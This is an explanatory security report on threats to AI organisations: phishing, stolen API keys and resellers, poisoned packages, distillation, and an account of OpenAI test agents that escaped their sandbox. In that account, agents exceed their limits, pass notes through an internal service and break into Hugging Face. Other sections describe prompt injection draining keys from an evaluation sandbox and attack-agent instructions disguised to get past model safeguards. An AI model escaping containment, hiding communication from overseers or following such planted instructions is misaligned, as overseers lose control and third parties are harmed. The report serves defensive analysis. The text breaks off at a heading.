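The FBI warns that its AI figures may be too low. They depend on victims noticing or suspecting AI, and victims can't tell from a well-written email whether AI wrote it. Victims can also wrongly blame AI, since a skilled impersonator on a poor phone line can sound like a cloned voice.

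Official figures are less helpful for the kinds of fraud described here. An FBI brochure puts the 2025 losses from business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or a supplier to get a company to send money, as in the Arup case, at $3 billion. Romance scams cost $929 million and employment fraud $363 million. The brochure does not give the share of any of these losses that involved AI.

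The Consumer Federation of America put the true cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, about seven times the FBI's figure, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The federation's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's, so it seems to have applied the same allowance for unreported crime to both and added no separate evidence about AI. Bengio and colleagues found that AI scams are well documented but that systematic data on their extent and severity are limited.

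### Why staff of AI organisations are exposed

Financial losses are also a poor measure of the danger to an AI laboratory, because an attacker may want a login rather than a payment. No experiment described here tested whether AI researchers are easier or harder to deceive than other people. The closest evidence is a demonstration in which Heiding and colleagues used their tool on a member of their own team. The tool inferred from public pages that the person was interested in AI safety and in the weaknesses of language models, and it found a paper and a collaborator's name. Its email praised the person's recent paper and invited them to join a project on AI threat modelling, with a link to the details and a deadline.

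Researchers often receive genuine invitations like this. Their papers list their colleagues, their websites describe their current work, and their recorded talks provide samples of their voices and faces. An attacker could add private details from old data leaks, as the activist behind GTG-50029 did with a search engine. There is probably far less information available about a payroll clerk at the same laboratory.

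Open collaboration also makes it harder for AI researchers to be suspicious. Much of their work involves sharing documents and code with people at other institutions, often without having met them. An unexpected link from a stranger might be a warning sign in an accounts department, but it may lead a researcher to a useful project. A rule against opening such links would stop some attacks, but it would also prevent a good deal of legitimate research.

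An impostor who is hired for a remote job does not need to break in, because the organisation provides an account and a laptop. Reading internal documents then looks like part of the job. The North Korean workers whom Anthropic described mainly wanted salaries, but a spy could get hired in the same way. A small safety group that recruits internationally and has no personnel department may find it particularly hard to check who an applicant is.

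Staff at AI organisations are worth deceiving because some of them can use an unreleased model or open a private evaluation set. Only a limited number of people have such access, but an attacker needs to deceive just one of them. As an invented example, suppose that 40 people have it and that each, independently, has a 5% chance of giving away a login in response to a personalised email. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. At four cents per email, the attempt would cost $1.60.

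## How do attackers reach AI organisations through keys, tools and suppliers?

An attacker who can't deceive a laboratory's staff may find it easier to get in through the companies and software the laboratory depends on. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers were targeting the software that connects models to other systems, and had made no breakthrough against the core security of leading models. Google makes such models itself, but Anthropic described the same pattern in September. Anthropic's clearest case is GTG-50020, a criminal group that attacked other AI companies while trying to get an unreleased Claude model.

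### GTG-50020: from hotel bookings to AI companies

GTG-50020 speaks Russian and used to break into hotel booking and financial technology platforms. Anthropic says GTG-50020 took about 26 gigabytes of data in one of those attacks and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, through extortion or a sale on criminal forums.

The group then used the same methods against an AI vendor with an automated evaluation sandbox, a closed-off environment where software runs tests. The group planted instructions in the sandbox that caused it to expose the credentials it held. These included the production API keys that the vendor's live services used for several model providers.

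Anthropic has not published the planted text. In general, such a prompt injection works if a model reads the attacker's text, has access to a secret and has a way to send it out. An evaluation sandbox can easily meet all three conditions. Suppose a company tests its customers' chatbots for rudeness, and a customer uploads conversations, one of which contains an instruction to copy the sandbox's settings into the test report. If the model obeys and the settings include API keys, the customer downloads the keys with the results, without having to break the sandbox's isolation.

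Once GTG-50020 had the vendor's keys, its system automatically switched to them from the group's own. The group kept attacking the vendor, and unrelated organisations at the same time, using models the vendor was paying for. The group then attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days from the same infrastructure. It had found one path that worked and repeated it at each company with small changes.

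The campaign was an AI-executed attack with an autonomous stage. People and agents shared the work in two ways. In one workflow, the operator wrote a file describing each target, and agents working in parallel looked for weaknesses, re-tested anything that seemed to give access and added it to a report. In the other, agents attacked web applications without supervision, using a freely available penetration-testing platform that exploited flaws in live systems as it found them.

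The group's stated goal was access to a pre-release Claude model, and it tried more than a dozen routes. According to Anthropic, all of them failed and the group never got into Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic is judging its own defences, though, and has an interest in reporting that they held. It doesn't name the thirty companies, say how many of them lost keys, or explain why the group wanted the model.

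### Why evaluators and small suppliers were the chosen route

Anthropic says that some groups look for restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. In these programmes, a developer gives selected outsiders a model or an ability that the public can't use. A laboratory can guard its own network closely, but outside testers need a working connection to a model to examine it before its release. An attacker who takes over a tester's account gets the same connection, and the tester may be a company of a dozen people with no security staff.

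Evaluators also tend to hold keys from several developers because they compare models. A single break-in can therefore give an attacker access to several companies' products, as it did for GTG-50020.

Many small AI companies also build on the same few components, such as LiteLLM, a gateway that lets software use models from different providers through a single connection. Anthropic saw several attackers target companies that had used LiteLLM to build services around other developers' models. The attackers used prompt injection and took the production keys from these companies' cloud systems. An attack that works on one such company will probably need little adjustment to work on another.

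However, a stolen customer key normally gives access only to the models the customer is allowed to use. Thirty sets of ordinary keys would not unlock an unreleased model unless one of the companies had early access to it. This may be why GTG-50020 failed, although Anthropic doesn't give a reason.

A laboratory can make early-access keys less useful to thieves by accepting them only from the tester's own network. Unit 42, the research and incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recommends such network boundaries against key theft. This restriction would not stop an attacker who runs commands inside the tester's sandbox, because those requests come from the tester's network, so the tester also has to keep early-access keys out of any environment that processes material from outsiders.

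### What a stolen key is worth

According to Anthropic, a stolen AI key gives its new holder something to sell, computing power at someone else's expense, and cover.

The computing power matters because agents use a lot of it. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Google calls the cost of premium models and powerful computers one of the main barriers for attackers who want to use AI. The barrier is lower for attackers who settle for a cheap model. Check Point found large ARTEX attacks that cost only a few hundred dollars. But an attacker who wants the best models for weeks has good reason to steal access. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used a single stolen key to run attacks for about three weeks.

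Attackers also steal computing power. In April 2026 an intruder used hijacked cloud accounts to rent high-performance processors at the victim's expense, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. UNC6508, an espionage group linked to China, ran its own model in compromised cloud environments during a campaign against American medical facilities. No model developer can observe or ban a model that runs this way.

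A stolen key gives an attacker cover because the developer sees the key owner's account. If the developer notices an attack and closes the account, it may cut off an innocent company's service while the attacker moves to the next key. Investigators also find it harder to connect attacks when each one appears under a different customer's name.

### From the exposed key to the reseller

Anthropic says that resellers' keys most commonly come from legitimate customers who left them in public code, phone apps, websites, chatbots or packaged software. Thieves also use phishing and infostealers (programs that copy the passwords saved on a computer), according to Unit 42. A thief who gets into a developer's account with enough privileges can also create new keys, remove the spending limit and switch off the alerts.

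Attackers now use agents to help collect credentials. In the second quarter of 2026, an attacker who had broken into a company's cloud systems used a coding chatbot and written instructions to plan, build and run a mass credential theft in less than six hours. The agents managed the scanning, fixed faults and changed network addresses without help. They took thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations, and their traffic seemed to come from the company whose systems they were using.

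Attackers then have to check which of the stolen keys work. Google found a server running a framework called Recon that sorted and tested more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for AI services. The security firm Pillar Security documented a full chain of finding, checking and selling access, which it named Operation Bizarre Bazaar. Techzine reports that Pillar's honeypots, decoy systems set up to attract attackers, recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. Because these sessions hit decoys, they are evidence of demand for stolen access, not a count of victims.

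The resellers run what Unit 42 calls transfer stations and Google calls "LLM Mixers". A customer sends a request to the reseller's server, which picks a working key from its pool and forwards the request to the provider. The server then returns the answer and deducts the price from the customer's credit. When an owner cancels a stolen key, the server switches to another without the customer noticing. Many of the advertisements appear on Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao. One advertisement offered Gemini 3.1 Pro for ¥32.9.

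Many buyers are developers who want cheaper access, and providers' regional restrictions also create demand. Other buyers collect answers in bulk to train competing models. Not all of the supply is stolen. Google has seen espionage groups experiment with tools that open accounts automatically, take advantage of free trials and pool many accounts behind one connection.

Google found prices for using AI models between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human*. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which providers bill model use. The range covers both leading models and jailbroken ones, whose safeguards someone has bypassed.

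The table lists Mandiant's LLMjacking cases alongside three others. The botnet case comes from the same article, and Business Standard (2026) describes the CrowdStrike case.

| Investigator | Case | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | LLMjacking of several companies' cloud systems, 2026 | Over $100,000 in a single day in some cases, $1 million in total in the worst |
| Google and Mandiant | A botnet (a network of hijacked machines) using leaked credentials | Millions of model requests in about 24 hours |
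| Unit 42 | Exposed credentials that reached a transfer station within minutes | Nearly $1 million |
| CrowdStrike | One financially motivated attacker, May 2026 | Nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes |

Incident responders see the worst cases, so a typical theft probably costs much less. Criminals also earn less than their victims lose. In a hypothetical case where a reseller charged a tenth of the official price, usage that cost the victim $1 million would bring in only $100,000.

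The bills grow so quickly because many providers set no limit on use and charge at the end of a billing period. A spending limit is the simplest remedy. If losses run at $100,000 a day, a daily limit of $5,000 would stop them after 72 minutes. It would also stop the company's own service for the rest of the day, so it helps to add an earlier alert for unusual spending. Unit 42 recommends both, along with keys that expire quickly. It sells products for this purpose, but a company can often set a limit without buying anything.

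### A reseller that didn't sell Claude

GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, offered cheap access to Claude but sent customers' requests to a different model. The group's software also installed a program that stole customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers.

Anthropic studied another operator who set up websites that promised discounts on several leading models. The operator used the sites to persuade visitors to install programs disguised as Claude Code and other popular AI tools. These programs copied every password and login session on the machine. If a victim noticed the theft and replaced a key, the program collected the new one. A victim therefore has to clean or replace the computer before issuing new keys.

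A small research group with a tight budget could be tempted by such an offer. It might publish false results as well as lose its passwords. For example, a researcher who uses a dishonest reseller to measure how often Claude refuses dangerous requests may be testing another company's model.

### The agent in Symantec's decoy

Some attackers bypass resellers and look for models that their owners have left open to the internet. The security firm Symantec set up a honeypot that imitated an unprotected AI service. By the time Symantec published its report on 21 October 2026, the honeypot had received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Some of the requests came from an agent built to carry out attacks.

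The agent needed a model to decide its actions, and it tried to use the decoy. Scaffolds generally send a model instructions and tool descriptions with the request, so Symantec received the agent's full instruction set. The instructions allowed the agent to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. It had about 74 tools for finding targets, exploiting common web software, stealing databases and passwords, and controlling botnets. The agent could also install cryptocurrency miners on victims' machines and reinfect machines that their owners had cleaned. To get past the safeguards of commercial models, the instructions presented credential theft as ordinary software development.

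The agent also searched for more exposed AI services. Each one it found could provide the computing power for further searches, at no cost to the operator.

Symantec's decoy did not run any of the tools, so the researchers learned what the attackers had designed the agent to do but not how well it worked. The agent had a limit of 100,000 actions, but Check Point's finding that ARTEX agents falsely claimed success is a reason to doubt that it could complete a long attack without going wrong. The evidence for the hijacking itself is stronger, because other researchers have observed it independently. On 19 March 2026, Zenity Labs recorded someone connecting HexStrike AI, a framework with more than 150 attack tools, to a model service they did not own.

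AI research groups often run open models on their own servers for experiments. If one of these servers accepts requests from anyone, an attacker can use its model to plan break-ins elsewhere. The attacks come from the attacker's machines, so the group may see nothing except a busy server. Requiring a login would prevent most of this misuse, and keeping a record of requests would reveal the rest.

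### Coding assistants as a way in

Assistants such as Claude Code can run commands, which makes them useful to an intruder who already has access to a programmer's work. In November 2026, Google described attacks in which MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, a suspected North Korean group, exploited this against cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe.

The group posed as recruiters, using profile photos that carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's tools put into AI-generated images. They invited targets to a meeting on a fake video platform, where something appeared to be wrong and the targets were asked to run a "diagnostic" script. The group gained its first access through the script, then moved into the organisation's internal code repositories.

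The group changed the Claude Code settings files in the repositories. A project's settings can make Claude Code run a command automatically at certain moments, and the changed settings made it download a backdoor called SOMBERMEME when it started. Because the repositories were shared, opening the project could infect the computer of a programmer who had never spoken to a recruiter.

The command came from the settings, not from a prompt injection, and did not depend on the model's judgement, so training Claude to refuse harmful requests would not have prevented it. The group also created GitHub access tokens and named them after Microsoft Copilot, another AI assistant, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. An administrator reviewing the tokens would probably take them for part of a normal installation.

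MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE's known victims in this campaign were not AI companies, but AI companies use the same assistants and recruit the same kind of programmer. Anthropic said in mid-2026 that Claude wrote most of the code the company added to its products and systems. An organisation that relies this heavily on an assistant should have a second person approve changes to the assistant's settings, as it would for changes to its software.

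ITPro reports that TeamPCP, a group that specialises in tampering with open-source software, altered the descriptions of software packages so that AI coding assistants would recommend malicious ones to programmers. The group's Dustmaker malware hides in the rarely opened folders where these assistants keep their project files, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. Other attackers have published malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, an agent with extensive access to its user's computer. The antivirus service VirusTotal now scans every add-on in OpenClaw's public marketplace.

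### Shai-Hulud, a worm in software packages

Programmers build much of their software from packages, ready-made code that they download from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). A package often depends on dozens of others, so an attacker who tampers with a popular package can reach thousands of organisations that have never heard of its author.

The worm Shai-Hulud, which appeared in 2025, spreads using programmers' credentials. When a programmer installs an infected package, the worm steals the passwords, keys and tokens on the machine. If any of them lets the programmer publish packages, the worm adds itself to those packages and releases new versions, which infect programmers who install them. It does not need a language model for this. It matters to AI organisations because of the credentials it steals. Unit 42 thinks credentials from such attacks could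 supply transfer stations for years.

KrebsOnSecurity (2026) links the worm to TeamPCP, which became known in late 2025 for hiding malicious code in hundreds of open-source tools and extorting its victims. On 11 May 2026 a variant called Mini Shai-Hulud hit TanStack, a widely used set of packages for building websites. *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages* (Paganini, 2026) describes how the attackers published 84 malicious packages by abusing TanStack's own publishing process. According to CyberInsider, the attackers compromised other projects in the same wave, including at least one owned by the French developer Mistral AI.

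OpenAI says in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that malware from the attack reached two employees' devices and took a limited number of credentials from the internal code repositories those employees could access. The company found no evidence that the attackers had reached customer data, production systems or intellectual property.

The repositories also contained signing certificates, which computers use to check that an app comes from OpenAI. A thief could use one to try to pass off malware as a genuine ChatGPT app. OpenAI found no sign of this but replaced the certificates, and Mac users had to update their OpenAI apps by 12 June.

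After an earlier incident involving Axios, another open-source library, OpenAI had begun setting its employees' machines to reject packages published too recently. This control would have blocked the infected package, but the two affected devices had not yet received the new settings. A threat model that listed the control as present would have been wrong about those two devices, though right about most of the company.

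The worm is no longer under its first operators' control. Its code leaked, and Bitdefender reports that a competition on Telegram offered a prize for the biggest attack built with it. A wave on 4 August hit more than 400 npm packages. Three weeks later, Australian police arrested two alleged members of TeamPCP, aged 21 and 23. According to ReversingLabs, the alleged leader said he had stopped working with the group in March and that someone else had taken over.

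### LiteLLM: two compromises of an AI gateway

A gateway such as LiteLLM is an especially valuable package for attackers to tamper with, because it handles its users' keys for every model provider they have connected. Bitdefender reports that the security firm CloudSEK found TeamPCP had collected secrets from more than 2,500 organisations by tampering with LiteLLM's code.

LiteLLM's automated build system used Trivy, a program that checks software for known flaws, and TeamPCP had compromised Trivy. TechInformed reports that LiteLLM thought this was the likely origin of the March 2026 attack, in which someone took over a maintainer's account. On 24 March the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes, according to Dholakia and Jaff in *Security Townhall Updates*.

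The attack reached Mercor within forty minutes. Mercor is a start-up valued at $10 billion that recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) recorded a claim by the extortion group Lapsus$ that it had taken about four terabytes from Mercor, including 939 gigabytes of source code. Reports that the data revealed customers' secret AI projects were still unconfirmed when Fortune wrote about them in April.

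Even without proof of such a loss, Meta paused its work with Mercor after the breach, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). A training-data supplier knows which skills a laboratory wants its next model to learn and how the laboratory judges the results, which is some of the information a laboratory most wants to keep private. The attackers put such knowledge at risk without having to enter Meta's network.

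Google recorded several cases in the second quarter of 2026 in which extortionists stole companies' models, prompts and AI source code and threatened to publish them.

LiteLLM released a clean version on 30 March, built by a new system with isolated environments and stricter checks (LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026)). But attackers got into its release process again on 21 October. The new malicious version stole credentials and could load tools to control a victim's machine remotely, according to *LiteLLM release v1.107.0 Compromised* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026). Customers on the private enterprise edition were not affected.

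An organisation can avoid many poisoned packages by waiting before it installs new releases. A one-day delay would have kept out both malicious versions of LiteLLM released in March, because PyPI deleted them within five and a half hours. But the delay would also hold back security fixes, and an agent may need only hours to turn a fix into an exploit. The organisation can let urgent fixes through early if someone first checks what has changed in the code. Checking that a package comes from its usual publisher is not enough, because the malicious LiteLLM versions also came from the usual publisher.

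## How are AI models copied through their own interfaces?

A company can also copy some of a rival model's abilities by distillation, which means training its own model on answers collected in bulk from the rival's. AI developers routinely distil their own models, but American developers call it an attack when a competitor secretly distils theirs on a large scale. In September 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories of doing this.

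### An ordinary training method

Researchers call the model that produces the answers the "teacher" and the model that learns from them, usually a smaller one, the "student". Toner (2026) dates the technique to 2015, when Google researchers developed it for image and speech recognition. In its classic form, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the teacher rates a photograph as 90% likely to show a dog, 9% a wolf and 1% a cat. The student learns from these numbers that dogs look more like wolves than like cats, which it could not learn from the label "dog" alone.

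A chatbot's customers normally see only its finished text, so outsiders have to train on written answers. In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest way to do this, training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's answer to each question more probable. Training reduces the average over all the collected examples of

−log p(teacher's answer | question),

where p is the probability that the student would give that answer. The student never needs the teacher's weights.

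Copying projects can use a small number of examples. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They then further trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that Reuters found this and other projects in more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

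According to Toner, people in the field largely accept distillation research as long as nobody uses it to build a commercial competitor to the teacher model. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing systems. Anthropic defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to reproduce a model's capabilities without authorisation. Such a campaign uses the same training method as the accepted research, but its secrecy, scale and lack of permission make it an attack.

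### From false accounts to training data

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the laboratories mostly get access through resellers known as transfer stations. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

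The distiller then designs questions around the abilities it wants to copy. Most of the campaigns targeted coding, logical reasoning and tool use, which agents also need. The most valuable material is the reasoning trace, the text a model writes as it works through a problem before answering. A student model trained on these intermediate steps can learn the method as well as the result. Google and Anthropic therefore usually show customers only a summary of the trace, and distillers try to get the full version. One laboratory tested more than 12,000 requests, each designed to draw out Claude's reasoning in a different way. Most failed, but it used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

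A teacher model can also grade answers. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use such grades in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. The student model then learns from Claude's judgement of answers that Claude did not write.

Before training, the distiller removes or repairs poor examples. Over ten days in June 2026, Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, put 770,609 exchanges through a process that used Claude to clean up reasoning the company had already taken from Claude.

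### The accusations and their volumes

On 12 February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that apparently aimed to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the full reasoning. It did not name a culprit but attributed such attempts in general to companies and researchers around the world.

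Eleven days later, Anthropic named three Chinese laboratories and said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them. It accused Alibaba in a letter to two US senators in June and published further cases in September. All the figures in the table come from Anthropic.

| Laboratory | Period of the count | Exchanges with Claude | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 | February 2026 |
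| Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | 22 April–5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | June 2026 |
| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | Over 151 million | September 2026 |
| Moonshot | May–July 2026 | Over 23 million | September 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | September 2026 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | September 2026 |
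| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | September 2026 |

The two Alibaba counts overlap in time, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The June figure comes from the letter quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Anthropic attributes the 151 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba, calls the campaign the largest it has measured, and says the answers helped train three versions of Qwen.

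Not every exchange was a training example. Most of Zhipu's were for cleaning data, Alibaba also used Claude to help develop its training systems, and Moonshot used it to serve customers. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests from users of its Kimi model to Claude without telling the users. It displayed Claude's answers as Kimi's and kept at least some of them for training. Anthropic says DeepSeek did the same to some people who used its models through coding tools. The forwarded material included working passwords for a Russian government database, so the practice also exposed users' secrets to a company they had not chosen to deal with.

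Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request made outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Alibaba had not responded to the Chinese newspaper Global Times when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article on the June letter. Moonshot has separately denied that distillation produced the gains in its Kimi K3 model and credits them to changes in the model's architecture.

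Anthropic attributes the campaigns with high confidence, citing network addresses, account data and, in some of the February cases, confirmation from other companies. Some of the account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. On 8 September, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which also names the laboratory StepFun.

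Inconsistent details weaken the agencies' support for the accusation. They write that DeepSeek used several American models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 only in August 2025, months after R1. The agencies also write that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, whereas Anthropic mentions only Opus models in its account of Moonshot. These discrepancies don't refute the main accusation, but they make the advisory an unreliable source on which models were used to train which others.

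### What the copier gets

The copier gets some of the teacher model's behaviour but not its weights. The copier still needs a capable model of its own and the computing power to train it. According to The Straits Times, distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities.

Protecting the weights, however, does not prevent distillation. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, points out that companies have spent heavily on guarding their weights, while distillers need only the model's answers. Once a copy exists, other laboratories can distil from it without contacting the original developer.

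The copy may also lack the original's safeguards. A distiller collects useful answers and has little reason to keep refusals, so the copy's training data may contain few examples of when to decline. Anthropic says that in its research, distillation from a leading model helped the student model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the collected exchanges contained little about those subjects. The company that trains the copy can add safeguards, but the original developer cannot force that company to add them.

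Copying probably improves the student model. Jacob Klein of Anthropic says the company has seen improvements when it distils its own models, although it has access to material that outsiders lack. Anthropic also reports significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. The distillers evidently valued the answers too, since when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

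It is much less certain how much of China's progress distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The findings of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) include the view that much of China's apparent progress rests on extracted capabilities. Cost comparisons are also uncertain. DeepSeek put the training cost of V3 at about $5.6 million, but the American agencies call this misleading because it leaves out the cost of data gained by distillation.

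Delays at laboratories that lose access might eventually provide better evidence of how much distillation contributes. In *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Lin quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who expects measures against distillation to affect updates to existing models sooner than new flagship models, which depend more on computing power. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 was already behind schedule in November 2026. But new American restrictions on overseas computing took effect that month, so the delay can't be used to measure what distillation had contributed.

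### Theft, breach of contract or competition?

Google calls unauthorised distillation both intellectual property theft and a breach of its terms. In April 2026 the White House accused China-based groups of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions for covert campaigns that "cross the line into IP theft", which implies he thinks some distillation is not IP theft.

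China's Commerce Ministry rejects the accusations as groundless. It argues that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, and that calling it an attack is a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Lawsuits against Anthropic give the charge of hypocrisy another basis. Music publishers allege that the company copied song lyrics without a licence to train Claude, with more than $3 billion at stake in one case. Anthropic contests the claims, arguing fair use. A distiller could likewise argue that a model may learn from text its developer doesn't own.

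That argument is strongest for ordinary answers that a customer has paid for. Reuters states that distillation is not illegal, and using such answers to train a competitor looks mainly like a breach of contract. The argument is weaker when access comes from stolen credit cards or API keys, because their owners have lost something whatever the thief does with the answers. Hidden reasoning is arguably closer to a trade secret, since the developer deliberately withholds it. Contract terms also have limits, because someone who buys answers from a third party may never have accepted them. Anthropic says SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

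The United States and China have made little progress towards agreeing on a boundary. At meetings in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their own regulator where ordinary use ends and organised collection begins. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the United States had not put any Chinese laboratory on its Entity List over distillation. The list restricts exports to the companies named on it. Lawfare doubted that the White House's plans would worry the laboratories much.

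### Why detection is difficult

A single request rarely reveals distillation. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks for expert data analysis with complete reasoning, which any business might send. The prompt becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Developers therefore look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and repetitive requests about a few valuable skills. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) also lists round-the-clock use and new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum usage.

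Spreading traffic across many accounts weakens some of these signals. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 850 per account, which a busy programmer's agent could also send in a working day. An alarm set at 1,000 requests a day would miss the average account. Forwarded requests are even harder to recognise because they come from real users with varied problems. A laboratory that buys old conversations sends no requests of its own.

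Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when distillers are rare. In a hypothetical example, 5,000 of a developer's million accounts belong to distillers. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 4,500 distillers and 9,950 innocent customers. If the developer banned every flagged account, fewer than a third of the bans would be correct.

Bans also have a limited effect on a distiller with accounts in reserve. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a network of accounts and act against all of them together. It can also demand proof of identity. Because distillers use several providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about them.

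Developers can also make the answers less useful for training. Claude summarises its reasoning, and a newer safeguard stops new API accounts from altering earlier parts of a conversation to make the model reveal more. Safeguards against misuse can help too. Zhipu gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills because the model's cyber safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, whose safeguards its staff considered weaker.

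The American agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, or sending their requests to a weaker model without telling them. Distillers already test answer quality to detect such measures, but an innocent customer may not. A safety group that sends one model thousands of similar questions to measure a dangerous ability can look like a distiller. If the developer secretly weakens the answers, the group will underestimate what the model can do, so it should arrange large evaluations with the developer in advance.

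## What happened when AI developers' own agents attacked other organisations?

AI developers test how well their own models can break into computer systems. During these tests, the model should be able to reach only practice targets inside its sandbox. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Anthropic then reviewed its past tests and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations.

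### A test with impossible tasks

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a "flag", data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI wanted to measure the full extent of its models' abilities, so it left out many of the safeguards in the models it provides to customers.

Most of the trouble came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that also took part. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist with long tasks and to work with other agents.

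The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw can't be exploited. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The agents rarely gave up, and those that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join in.

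### Warnings from May to July

OpenAI's technical report traces the behaviour to training runs in May. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from online documents but had no internet access. It tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages. Four days later, another agent used the same service to leave a note asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. By 26 May agents had also found a way to reach the internet through it.

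OpenAI's staff saw parts of this. In late May, one team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June, an alarm led responders to ExploitGym agents that were scanning the research network, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July, the agents used the package service so heavily that it crashed, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

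Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The company's alarms had worked at least twice, but the leaders who dealt with the crash did not know what the message board meant. More alarms would have solved that problem only if someone had also connected them and had the authority to stop the tests.

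### The intrusion

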